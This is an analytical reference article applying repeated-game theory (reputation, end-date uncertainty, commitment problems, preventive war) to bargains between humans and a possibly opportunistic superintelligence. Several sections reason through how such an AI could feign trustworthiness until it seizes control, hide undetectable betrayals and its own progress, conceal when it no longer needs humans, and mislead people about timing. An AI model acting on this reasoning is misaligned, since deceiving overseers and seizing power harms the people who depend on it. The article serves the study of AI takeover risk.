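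The guarantee also requires opponents who care only about the current round. Wolitzky explains that a patient opponent may suspect the player of behaving well only until it is trusted, and good conduct before then cannot disprove the suspicion. Humanity, as a lasting player with a great deal to lose, could reasonably suspect a superintelligence of this.

Even when reputation guarantees the AI a good payoff, it doesn't guarantee one for humans. In Pei's game, the long-lived player would most like to commit to honouring trust at random, with the lowest probability at which the other players will still trust it. Suppose humans gain 1 when the AI honours a bargain and lose 1 when it breaks one, while the AI gets 1 for honouring and 2 for breaking. An AI with a reputation for honouring half its bargains would then average 1.5 a round, and humans would average 0.

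### What humans can observe

Milgrom and Roberts suggested that a firm might fight every entrant because it had bound itself in advance. In *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) ask whether a rational firm would choose to bind itself. In their version of the chain-store game, the monopolist can, with small probability, bind itself to a plan for all the towns, and entrants see the plan with a small chance of error. That chance of error destroys the reputation effect completely, so every entrant comes in and the monopolist never fights.

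This happens because, in equilibrium, entrants already know which plan a monopolist that can bind itself would choose. They treat any other plan they observe as an error, so changing the plan does not change their beliefs. Suppose the plan includes some fights, the last of them in town 15 of 20. A fight there deters no later entrant, so the monopolist would rather leave it out unless entrant 15 is certain to stay away. But a monopolist that could not bind itself would have copied the plan up to that point, so entrant 15 has learned nothing about which kind it faces. It still thinks a fight is unlikely, so it enters. The same argument rules out a last fight in any town, so the plan contains no fights.

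An AI that could bind itself would face the same difficulty in the trust game. It would gain by planning to seize in the last round when humans might supply, and humans would attribute any sign of this plan to error. Knowing this, humans would withhold in that round, and then in the one before.

Adolph and Wolfstetter acknowledge that they left out plans that involve chance. In a related model by the economist Kyle Bagwell, such plans allow an equilibrium where commitment keeps its value. A better reply here is that Adolph and Wolfstetter's result concerns commitments that a player chooses for gain. If an AI honours its bargains because of the goals that training gave it, it is not looking for a more profitable plan, and the original Kreps–Wilson argument still applies.

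Humans may also be unsure of what the AI has done. Suppose they see a suspicious event that is ten times as likely if the AI is opportunistic as if it is committed. If they were 90 per cent sure it was committed, their confidence falls to 47 per cent. If a long clean record had made them 99.9 per cent sure, it falls only to 99.0 per cent (calculated for this reference). An AI with an excellent reputation can therefore occasionally betray humans without losing much of their confidence.

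Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a reputation eventually collapses in an endless game where short-lived opponents see only noisy signals of a long-lived player's actions. An opportunistic player loses almost nothing from each small betrayal, but betrayals accumulate, and in the long run opponents almost surely learn the player's type. When opponents can see every action, a reputation can last forever, because the first betrayal would end it.

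Their result is compatible with a high average payoff for a patient player because, as Wolitzky notes, this average depends mainly on roughly the first 1/(1 − δ) rounds (about 100 if δ is 0.99), and the reputation may fade after that. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing doubt about the player's type. In one model Wolitzky describes, a small chance in each round that the player changes type is enough. Retraining might renew doubt about an AI's type, but it would also make the AI's past conduct a poorer guide to its future conduct.

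Humans would notice if a promised vaccine formula failed to arrive or if the AI occupied a power station. They would be much less likely to notice a hidden flaw in software it wrote for them or secret preparations for a later seizure. Cripps and colleagues assume that with enough signals, opponents could work out how the player is behaving. A superintelligence could choose betrayals that humans cannot detect, and so keep a reputation it no longer deserved.

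### Faithful and faithless AIs that look the same

In *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, another online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares base their case against bargains on the claim that humans cannot distinguish an AI that would keep a deal from one that would not. Humans would treat the two alike, so an AI with inhumane goals would gain nothing by keeping its word. Even an AI that could bind itself to a deal could not prove to humans that it had done so.

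The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the AI to a used-car salesman. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart stands to gain $2,000 or lose $8,000, and so must be at least 80 per cent sure that the car works (calculated for this reference). If the buyer is less sure than that, even an honest salesman with a working car cannot sell it.

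Much of this also holds in the reputation model. Humans in that model cannot observe the AI's type either, and a committed AI loses trade because they cannot be sure it is committed.

The conclusion that an AI gains nothing by acting faithfully depends on the deal having no earlier rounds, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares consider. In repeated trade, humans treat faithful and opportunistic AIs alike only until one of them seizes what it wants, so an opportunistic AI can gain a great deal by acting faithfully, even though nobody can look inside it. The argument is therefore much weaker against the interim promise.

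The argument also concerns only AIs that would keep their bargains for a reward. A committed AI would keep them anyway, so the argument is not evidence about how likely such an AI is. Yudkowsky and Soares have separate reasons for thinking it very unlikely, but they give no probability, and a one-off deal with everything at stake hardly requires one. If a betrayal would harm humans 99 times as much as an honoured bargain would benefit them, they should refuse even an AI that they think is 90 per cent likely to be committed.

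### Where a committed AI could come from

For reputation to work when both sides know the end date, humans must think the AI might honour a bargain even in the last round. It is not enough for them to think it might be less tempted to seize. Pei shows that in an endless trust game, a player can benefit from the other side's doubt about how tempting it finds betrayal, even though every possible type of player would gain by betraying. If both sides knew which round was last, every type would betray in that round, and trade would unravel backward from there.

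An AI might keep its promises because it values doing so for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans have this motive because natural selection could not easily produce people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake, so it produced an instinctive dislike of cheating instead. They doubt that AI training would produce the same dislike. If developers trained an AI on examples of kept deals, they would expect it to develop a related but distorted preference, as far from keeping deals as a taste for ice cream is from reproductive success. They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, and some language models do cooperate in a round they know is the last.

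Unlike evolution, developers can reward promise-keeping directly, but they can reward only the behaviour they see. If a large prize lies ahead, an opportunistic AI that understands its situation will keep its promises in training as reliably as a committed one. Such training might raise p considerably, but the developers would still not know which type they had produced.

A second possible source is an AI that chooses one policy for the whole relationship instead of deciding afresh in each round. In the five-round game with every payoff at 1, always honouring earns 5 if humans can foresee it, while a policy of seizing at the end earns 0 if they can foresee that, because backward induction then stops them from ever supplying. Yudkowsky and Soares describe FairBot, a program that makes a similar choice in a single prisoner's dilemma. It examines the other program's code and cooperates if it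 can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Humans cannot examine an AI in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most likely AI is one that keeps its deals only with those who can tell whether it will, and such an AI would be opportunistic towards humans.

An AI cannot sustain trust by committing in advance to a policy that humans cannot see. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel 1986) changes the order of moves in Selten's game so that the monopolist settles its response before each entrant decides, without the entrant seeing it. Deterrence then becomes an equilibrium even though everyone knows the monopolist's payoffs. The same change does not make trust an equilibrium in the trust game. A monopolist whose threat deters entry never has to carry it out, but an AI that humans trust does have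 to carry out its policy, and it would earn more from a hidden policy of seizing.

Partial visibility might help. Suppose the AI fixes its policy at the start, an inspection detects a plan to seize in round 5 with probability d, and humans never supply if they detect one. Planning to seize then earns 6 × (1 − d) on average, which is less than the 5 from always honouring if d is above 1/6. If the final seizure brings an extra 100 instead of 1, d must be above 95 per cent (both thresholds were calculated for this reference). Adolph and Wolfstetter's argument implies a further problem if the inspection can also raise false alarms. Once humans believed that every AI had good reason to choose a faithful policy, they would dismiss any alarm as false, and the AI could safely plan to seize again. The inspection would therefore deter seizure only if humans acted on alarms they believed were false.

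Developers might also train AIs to follow the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. If the law required AIs to honour their agreements with humans, a law-following superintelligence would still honour them after the end date, even if no court could force it to. An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 3*, connects the idea to promises made before AGI about what will happen after it, such as an agreement between two leading nations not to race. Such promises are harder to believe when AIs are willing to break the law.

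The AI would have to put obeying the law above its other goals, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether developers could build an AI that does. Even if they could, the AI would be committed only to whatever the law required at the time. A legislature could repeal the law that protected humans, and a superintelligence might find lawful ways to persuade it to do so. In May 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) still called law-following AI a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

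None of these proposals includes an estimate of p for a superintelligence. For small, frequent trades in which humans risk little, a guess may be good enough, since even a tenfold error in p only slightly changes the number of rounds needed. For a last bargain with everything at stake, humans would need to know whether p was nearer 50 per cent or 99 per cent. They could not learn this from the AI's earlier behaviour if it had enough to gain from waiting, because it would have behaved the same way in either case.

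## Doubt about the end date

In the reputation models, both sides know which round is the last, and humans are unsure only about what kind of AI they face. But the end date may be just as uncertain. Nobody can say in which year robots will first repair a server hall more cheaply than people do. How this doubt affects the bargain depends on who has it. The analysis from here on assumes that humans know the AI is opportunistic, to keep doubt about the date separate from doubt about the AI's type.

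### When neither side can see the end coming

The hazard, h, is the probability that the current round is the last, given that the end has not yet come. Suppose it is the same in every round and the AI is no better than humans at recognizing the last one. The AI already gives a payoff in the next round a weight of δ. That round now takes place only with probability 1 − h, so the weight falls to δ(1 − h). The doubt works like extra impatience. If humans stop supplying after a seizure, the AI honours the bargain as long as

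δ(1 − h) ≥ g/(a + g).

With every payoff at 1 and δ at 0.99, the AI honours the bargain at any hazard up to 49 per cent, even though trade at that limit lasts only about two rounds on average. A game of exactly a thousand rounds supports no trade. The limit is much lower if a seizure is worth a lot to the AI. With g at 99 times a and δ at 0.999, the hazard must stay below about 0.9 per cent (both limits were calculated for this reference).

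This equivalence is standard in the theory of repeated games. In *AI4GCC*, a comment on a competition in which AI agents negotiate over a simulated climate, Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023) warn that a fixed number of rounds may prevent cooperation. They suggest drawing the number from a geometric distribution, the distribution that a constant hazard produces.

The AI honours the bargain even in the last round because it cannot tell that round from any other. This uncertainty protects only the interim promise, since the AI will eventually notice that it no longer needs anything from humans.

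A hazard that changes over time is more dangerous. If it rises permanently to a level at which later trade is worth less to the AI than a seizure, the bargain unravels from that point, as it does when human usefulness gradually declines. In the model in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002), a history of cooperation makes cheating steadily less attractive, so players may cooperate even in a last round that they can all foresee. But if the chance of another round falls over time, cheating can become the better choice in a single round in the middle. Players who expect that failure have less reason to cooperate earlier, and may never build up the history that would have made them trustworthy at the end.

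### A latest possible date

Suppose that the end could come in any round from 1 to 100, with equal probability, and that everyone accepts 100 as the limit. The hazard, which is the chance that the current round is the last, is only 1 per cent in round 1. If it stayed there, the AI would have good reason to honour the bargain. But it rises to 2 per cent in round 51, 50 per cent in round 99 and 100 per cent in round 100. If the parties reach round 100, they know it is the last, so the AI would seize and humans would withhold. In round 99 the AI therefore has no later trade to protect, whether or not another round follows, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1, as before.

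The short proof for a fixed number of rounds also works here, because if there is a latest possible end date, there is also a last round in which humans would ever supply. The proof does not depend on how likely each date is or on what either side privately knows about the end date.

In *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019) told pairs of players that their game would last between 7 and 17 rounds, and let each player choose whether to learn the exact number. In theory the choice makes no difference, because players who don't learn it can still use backward induction from round 17.

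Taken literally, the result means that very unlikely events can have large effects. Suppose the hazard is 1 per cent a round and everyone knows that the game must stop at round 1,000 if it is still going. The chance of reaching that round is about 1 in 23,000 (calculated for this reference), yet the limit rules out trade from the start. By the same logic, humans should refuse to sell zinc today because the Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, which few people would accept. Withholding in round 1 because of what would happen in round 1,000 requires 1,999 layers of knowledge about each other's reasoning. A slight suspicion that the AI is committed would probably stop such a distant limit from affecting the early rounds.

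A nearby limit on the end date is a more serious threat. If both sides accept that a robot factory will replace human repairers within ten years, uncertainty about the exact year does little to help the bargain.

### When only the AI recognizes the last round

The AI may know the end date even if humans do not. Suppose there is no agreed latest date. The derivation that follows is original to this report.

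The AI seizes in the last useful round. In any earlier round, it can seize at once for a + g, or honour the bargain for a and seize in the next round for a + g. Waiting is at least as good if a + δ(a + g) ≥ a + g, or δ ≥ g/(a + g), which is also the condition for honouring bargains in an endless relationship. An AI this patient therefore honours every bargain before the last useful round.

Humans know that this is the plan. In each round, they face a probability h that the end has come and they will lose ℓ, and a probability 1 − h that it has not and they will gain b. They supply if (1 − h)b ≥ hℓ, or

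h ≤ b/(b + ℓ).

| A seizure costs humans | Highest hazard at which they supply | Average length of the relationship at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| as much as a bargain brings (ℓ = b) | 50% | 2 rounds |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 10 rounds |
| 99 times as much | 1% | 100 rounds |
| 999 times as much | 0.1% | 1,000 rounds |

Humans who trade on these terms are certain to be betrayed in the end, but they accept this because they expect enough honoured bargains first to make up for the loss. If the final loss ℓ is 99b and the hazard is 1 per cent, they can expect 99 honoured bargains, whose gains exactly offset that loss. If the hazard is 0.5 per cent, they can expect 199 honoured bargains and a net gain of 100b.

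An AI that recognizes the last round only when it arrives behaves the same way as one that has known the end date from the start, because in each earlier round it only needs to know that the end has not come yet.

The hazard must also stay low. Suppose ℓ is 99b, so that humans will bear a risk of at most 1 per cent a round, and they can foresee that the hazard will be 2 per cent from round 50 onwards. They would stop supplying in round 50, so an AI that was still trading in round 49 would seize, even if its own end date was decades away. Humans foresee this too and withhold in round 49, and trust unravels back to round 1. Randomizing could delay the point at which humans stop, because if some AIs with early end dates seized ahead of time, the remaining AIs would be safer to deal with. But early seizures must also stay within the 1 per cent limit, so they cannot indefinitely offset end dates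 that arrive at 2 per cent a round.

The bargain can survive if the hazard exceeds the limit only briefly. Suppose every payoff and δ equal 1, so that the limit is 50 per cent, and the hazard is 10 per cent in every round except one bad round, when it is 55 per cent. An AI whose end date falls in the bad round seizes one round early with a probability of 18 per cent. This raises the risk in the earlier round from 10 to 19 per cent, still well below the limit, and lowers the risk in the bad round to exactly 50 per cent. Humans then supply in the bad round half the time, which is just enough to make the AI willing to wait.

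The length of a round matters here as it does for reputation. If humans would lose a fixed multiple of one day's trade in a seizure, the limit applies to the daily hazard, and even 1 per cent a day is well below it. If they would lose 99 years' worth of trade whenever the seizure came, the limit is about 1 per cent a year, however many rounds they divide the bargain into.

### Slightly different information

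Both sides can know that the end date is finite without the date being common knowledge. In 1987, the economist Larry Samuelson showed that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can then have equilibria in which the players cooperate for part of the game. Earlier explanations assumed that players knew nothing about the number of rounds, while Samuelson gave each player some private information about it.

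*Time to Defect* (Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke, 2007) describes an experiment that provides a simple way to set this up. One player is told the true number of rounds and the other a slightly smaller number, and neither knows which number it has. The version below, worked out for this report, applies the same setup to the trust game with a difference of one round. Let b, ℓ, a and δ be 1, and let g, the AI's extra gain from seizing, be ½. The true number of rounds is 20.

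Suppose first that the AI hears "20" and humans hear "19". The AI thinks the game is equally likely to last 20 or 21 rounds. In round 20, it would get 1.5 by seizing. If it honours, it gets 1 and an even chance of another round in which it could seize. Together these are worth 1.75, so it honours. Because humans heard "19", they know by round 20 that this round is the last. They can still safely supply because they also know that the AI doesn't know this.

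If the AI hears "19" and humans hear "20", the AI knows in round 20 that the game is about to end, and it seizes. To humans who hear "20", the AI is equally likely to have heard "19" and seize, or to have heard "21" and honour the bargain in rounds 20 and 21. On average they gain ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = ½ by supplying. The AI therefore honours either all 20 bargains or the first 19.

Both sides know that the game will last no more than 21 rounds, but the induction still cannot begin, because the AI that heard "20" thinks humans may have heard "21", humans who heard "21" would think the AI might have heard "22", and so on without limit. If everyone knew that no number could be higher than 30, an AI that heard "30" would know for certain which round was last, and trade would unravel from there. *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) uses a gap of five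 rounds in its version of the experiment. In theory, players may either defect throughout or cooperate until the second-last round, since both are equilibria.

In *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), Abraham Neyman proved that a tiny departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds, T, is enough to allow cooperation. The departure is small in three ways. First, the players always know T to within a few rounds either way, and in an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a margin of one round is enough. Second, with probability 1 − ε they know T exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to order εT. If T is 1,000 and ε is 1 per cent, both know T, both know that both know it, and so on for ten layers. Third, T differs from its average by an exponentially small amount.

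The earlier version of the result covers any one-shot game, not just the prisoner's dilemma, and any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. If the game is repeated enough times, it has an equilibrium close to that outcome. Milchtaich and Weiss add that Neyman's construction needs some chance, possibly very small, that the game will last longer than any given number of rounds. If the number of rounds had a firm upper limit, backward induction would apply again.

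These results are less reassuring for a bargain in which humans could lose everything. Neyman's equilibria come close to full cooperation over a long game taken as a whole, so they still allow a betrayal near the end. In the 20-round example, humans would refuse to supply in round 20 if they stood to lose more than twice as much from a seizure as they gain from a bargain, and the equilibrium would collapse. The example also works only if the AI might be unsure whether a round is the last.

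### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will match humans, and they define this differently. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) compares several forecasts and notes that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of its panel would agree that AI could outperform a strong professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In spring 2026, the median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

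In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect much faster progress. In November 2026, they estimated a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The corresponding years for the automation of every occupation were 2037 and 2116.

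The next table, calculated for this reference, converts these forecasts into yearly hazards. The last column gives the largest loss, in years of honoured trade, that humans could risk at the highest hazard in the row. It treats each event as the end date and assumes that only the AI would recognize it.

| Forecast | Hazard at first | Hazard later | Largest loss humans could risk |
|---|---|---|---|
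| Grace and colleagues, every task | 2.6% (2023–2027) | 2.9% (2027–2047) | 34 years |
| Grace and colleagues, every occupation | 0.75% (2023–2037) | 0.74% (2037–2116) | 132 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 1.7% (2026–2039) | 2.0–2.7% (2039–2100) | 36 years |
| Lifland and colleagues, all white-collar work | 31–60% (to the end of 2027) | – | 8 months to 2 years |

The surveys imply a nearly flat hazard. Averaging may partly explain this, because a group can produce a flat curve even if each member expects the hazard to rise steeply around a particular year. A rising hazard is more plausible if AI speeds up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the probability that automated research will dramatically accelerate progress in the coming decade as 20 per cent in the median expert estimate and 8 per cent in the median estimate of superforecasters, who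 are generalists with strong forecasting records. By November, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. This was the biggest reason Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier.

None of these forecasts is quite about the end date. Human labour may stay useful after AI can do every office job, if people still have to build and repair things. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that economists expect 55 per cent of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050 even if AI progresses rapidly, down from 62.6 per cent in 2025. But the forecasts start from today, whereas the bargain starts once a superintelligence exists. Much of the forecast wait would have passed by then, and the hazard could be far higher than the surveys imply.

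The forecasts are also unstable. According to Thompson, the forecast on the site Metaculus for the arrival of the first general AI moved from 2043 in 2020 to 2033 in 2025. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. But FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) shows that several prominent forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues expected all occupations to be automated about 70 years after machines could do all tasks. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap.

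People disagree so much about the end date that there is no latest date everyone accepts, at least not a near one. The median expert gives a 20 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2100, and in some economic models people do paid work forever. The strict argument from a known limit is therefore weak today, though it could become strong again if it became clear when the end would come.

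### Would the AI know, and would it tell?

A superintelligence would probably know the end date better than humans, because the date depends on the AI's own goals, costs and research progress. The AI may even choose the date, by deciding when to build the machines that replace human workers. Humans have predicted much simpler things badly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little. Lifland and colleagues report that METR's estimate implied an AI-driven acceleration so large that, less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given it a chance below 4 per cent.

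The case in which only the AI recognizes the last round therefore fits best, and in that case the AI gains by keeping the date to itself. Suppose every payoff and δ are 1 and the hazard is 10 per cent. With the date hidden, the AI can expect nine honoured bargains and a final seizure, worth 11 to it and 8 to humans. If it announced the date and humans believed it, trade would unravel and both would get nothing. Humans would be right not to ask, as long as the hazard stayed below their limit. (The results in this paragraph and the next two are this reference's own.)

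When the hazard is close to the limit, the AI has a further motive to persuade humans that the end is far away. Humans would have no reason to believe its word, since an AI in its last round would say the same. Even with proof, they would face much the same risk. Suppose the AI could prove in each round that it would still need humans in the next one, and humans supplied only when they saw the proof. The AI would have no proof to offer in the last useful round, so it would seize one round earlier, when it could still provide proof.

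Humans would gain most by learning the end date in secret, much as they would by secretly learning the AI's type. They could then supply in every round except the last.

An AI could in principle choose not to know when the bargain will end. Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues suggest that staying ignorant of the number of rounds can signal an intention to cooperate, because a player who does not know which round is last cannot plan to defect in it. They also point out that the signal is ambiguous, since a player who never means to cooperate has no use for the number either. A superintelligence would find it hard to stay ignorant of whether it still needs its own suppliers, and harder still to prove that it was ignorant.

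Humans might still see the end of the bargain coming if AI improves gradually. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers and found that AI is improving steadily across a broad range of text-based tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps. Success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 per cent in mid-2024 to over 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. But the tested systems had no reason to hide their abilities, and an AI secretly preparing to do without humans could hide its progress.

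Even if humans could see the end date approaching, the bargain would fail if the AI could predict when they would become alarmed and stop supplying it, because it would seize control just before then. The AI would have a reason to keep honouring the bargain only if it found the timing of their alarm as hard to predict as they found the end date.

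## Why humans might break the bargain first

Humans who saw the end of the bargain coming could stop supplying the AI, but they could also attack it while they still had a fair chance of winning. The trust game leaves out the option to attack. For Salib and Goldstein, an attack includes anything humans do to stop an AI from pursuing its goals, such as shutting it down, retraining it or taking total control of it.

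Their motive would come from the problem Mohseni describes, that a party whose power is rising cannot bind itself to today's terms.

### Fighting before the odds get worse

War puzzles game theorists because it destroys things the two sides could have shared. Salib and Goldstein imagine a conflict that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more.

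Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed how such a peace can fail when one side is about to become stronger, even if both sides agree about the odds and understand each other's aims perfectly. In his model, the rising side demands a share in every round, and the declining side accepts or fights. Once the rising side is stronger, it leaves the other just enough to prevent a war. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

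This example, worked out for this reference, applies Salib and Goldstein's figure to repeated rounds. Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources in each round, and the discount factor δ is 0.95, so all present and future resources are worth 20 today. A war would destroy a fifth of that total and leave the winner with the remaining 16. Humans have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now, but a 46 per cent chance from the next round on.

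Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 16 = 8 to humans. If they wait, a war in the next round will be worth 0.46 × 16 = 7.36, and the AI will offer them terms worth exactly that. Even if the AI gives them everything in the current round, waiting is worth 1 + 0.95 × 7.36 = 7.99, so humans do slightly better by attacking. The AI would rather concede more than fight, since a peace worth 8 to humans would leave it with 12 instead of 8. But it has nothing more to give in this round, and humans have no reason to believe its promises about later rounds.

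The speed of the change matters more than its size. If the same fall came one percentage point at a time, the AI could prevent a war by giving humans between 53 and 55 per cent of the resources in each of those four rounds. At that pace, humans' chance of winning could fall to zero without their ever having a reason to attack.

Fearon's main historical case is 1914, when German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

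### Powell's general condition

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition that covers many conflicts of this kind. Let B be the value of everything the two sides have to divide from now on, and let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what each could secure by fighting in round t. Side 1 is the rising one. Peace is bound to fail if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left-hand side is how much strength the rising party gains in one round, and the right-hand side is what the two parties save by not fighting. The rising party can credibly offer everything in the current round, plus whatever later rounds are worth beyond what it could win by fighting. If the declining party can secure more than that by attacking now, no credible offer will stop it.

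In the example, B is 20 and each side could secure 8, so peace saves 4. When the AI's chance of winning rises to 54 per cent, the left-hand side of Powell's condition is only 0.21, far too low to meet it. The AI's chance would have to rise to about 79 per cent, leaving humans with a 21 per cent chance. The gap between 46 and 21 per cent depends on who benefits from later peace. Fearon's rising side keeps everything that peace saves, whereas Powell's condition allows for the rising side giving all of those savings to the other side.

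The table assumes that humans now have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and shows how far that chance must be about to fall before they do better by attacking (this reference's calculations).

| Who gets what peace saves in later rounds | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gets all of it | 41.7% | 46.1% | 49.2% |
| The two sides share it equally | 29.2% | 33.6% | 36.7% |
| Humans get all of it | 16.7% | 21.1% | 24.2% |

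The top row applies to an AI that can make humans choose between its terms and a fight. As long as humans can withhold something the AI wants, they should be able to get better terms. They lose this leverage at the end date, so a smaller shift in power is then enough to make an attack worthwhile for them.

Powell found the same mechanism in wars that start because striking first gives an advantage. A side that decides not to attack gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the opponent. If war destroys a fifth of what the sides are dividing, no division can keep both from attacking once striking first, rather than second, improves a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon compares the parties to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. Repeated dealings do not help them, because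 the one who is shot cannot retaliate later.

Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Humans who sell chips or power stations to an AI face a similar problem. In Fearon's analysis, a series of concessions need not lead to war if each changes the odds of winning only slightly. In Powell's version, war between very patient sides is certain only if a single concession shifts those odds by a large amount, again at least 25 points if war destroys a fifth. Humans would therefore be safer selling such things in small lots.

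Powell adds a motive to fight that applies even if the odds of winning stay the same. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might itself drive the United States to war. Guarding against a powerful AI could be a similar burden. If humans can count on half of the resources in every round of the example but have to spend more than a tenth of the total on guarding against the AI, they do better to fight at even odds (this reference's calculation).

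### Whether humans could know the odds and act together

The decision in the example depends on a single percentage point. If humans expected their chance of winning to fall to 47 per cent instead of 46, waiting could be worth 8.14 and they would keep the peace. Nobody could estimate the outcome of a war with a superintelligence that precisely. Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that mistakes about relative strength are especially likely between humans and AIs with broadly human abilities, because those abilities are hard to measure. Humans could attack because they wrongly believed their position was declining, or fail to notice a real decline.

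The example also treats humanity as one player, as Salib and Goldstein's models do. But Salib and Goldstein point out that a company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. A company might therefore attack when humanity as a whole would do better to wait. Powell describes a similar problem inside states, where a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would help it stay in office. Other people might refuse to join an attack because they benefit from trade with the AI.

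In the example, defeat is worth 0, the same as surviving with nothing. If humans consider extinction much worse than surviving with nothing, they have more reason to accept a bad peace. Even if they are offered everything in the current round, they would do better to wait than to fight if they put the difference between those two outcomes at more than 14, or 70 per cent of the value of all present and future resources (this reference's calculation).

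Humans could not count on keeping a war with the AI small. Salib and Goldstein expect each side to try to disable the other permanently, because a survivor could strike back. According to an online summary of Goldstein's paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War*, the two sides may also find it hard to agree on limits such as sparing cities, since an AI may have no cities or civilians of its own.

### Trade and the Thucydides Trap

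Salib and Goldstein call the pressure to attack a rising rival the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the alarm this caused in Sparta. They accept that this pressure would undermine a simple human promise not to shut AIs down. Such a promise only transfers something from humans to AIs, and humans who expected to be weaker later would be tempted to break it. Salib and Goldstein argue that contract and property rights avoid this problem because trade makes both sides better off.

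This is true if enough trade is still to come. Suppose humans' chance of winning is about to fall from 50 to 40 per cent, and the AI will keep whatever peace saves. Without trade, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.95 × 6.4 = 7.08, so humans attack. Now suppose trade also brings them 0.1 in every round of peace. If peace lasts forever, this trade is worth 2, which raises the value of waiting to 9.08, so humans keep the peace. The same trade would not be enough if their chance of winning were about to fall to zero, because waiting would then be worth only 3.

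An end date weakens the argument further. In the case of the fall to 40 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only if trade lasts at least 13 more rounds. If only 12 remain, humans do better to attack, even though each round would benefit both sides. This assumes that the AI would honour every bargain up to the end. If both sides know the end date and humans know that the AI is opportunistic, trade unravels from the first round, leaving no gains from trade to offset the advantage of fighting now. (The figures in this paragraph and the one before are this reference's own.) The escape from the trap therefore depends on an open-ended future, as does the rest of Salib and Goldstein's case for trade.

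Trade may also speed up the shift in power. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI that humans could have defeated with heavy losses, but that uses its earnings to become too strong for them. Giving the AI rights would then have delayed the conflict and made it worse. They propose attaching duties to the rights, such as a ban on AIs improving their own abilities without human oversight, and strengthening human defences.

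Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its new strength or transferring some of it to its rival, since this may save it from attack. An AI might accept limits on its growth for the same reason, as long as humans could check that it kept to them. If it could grow in secret, accepting limits would do little to reassure them.

### When both sides have a reputation to protect

Fearon mentions another way to avoid an early attack. If the declining side could commit itself to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no need to attack now. A reputation for toughness might make that threat believable, but the AI might want such a reputation too.

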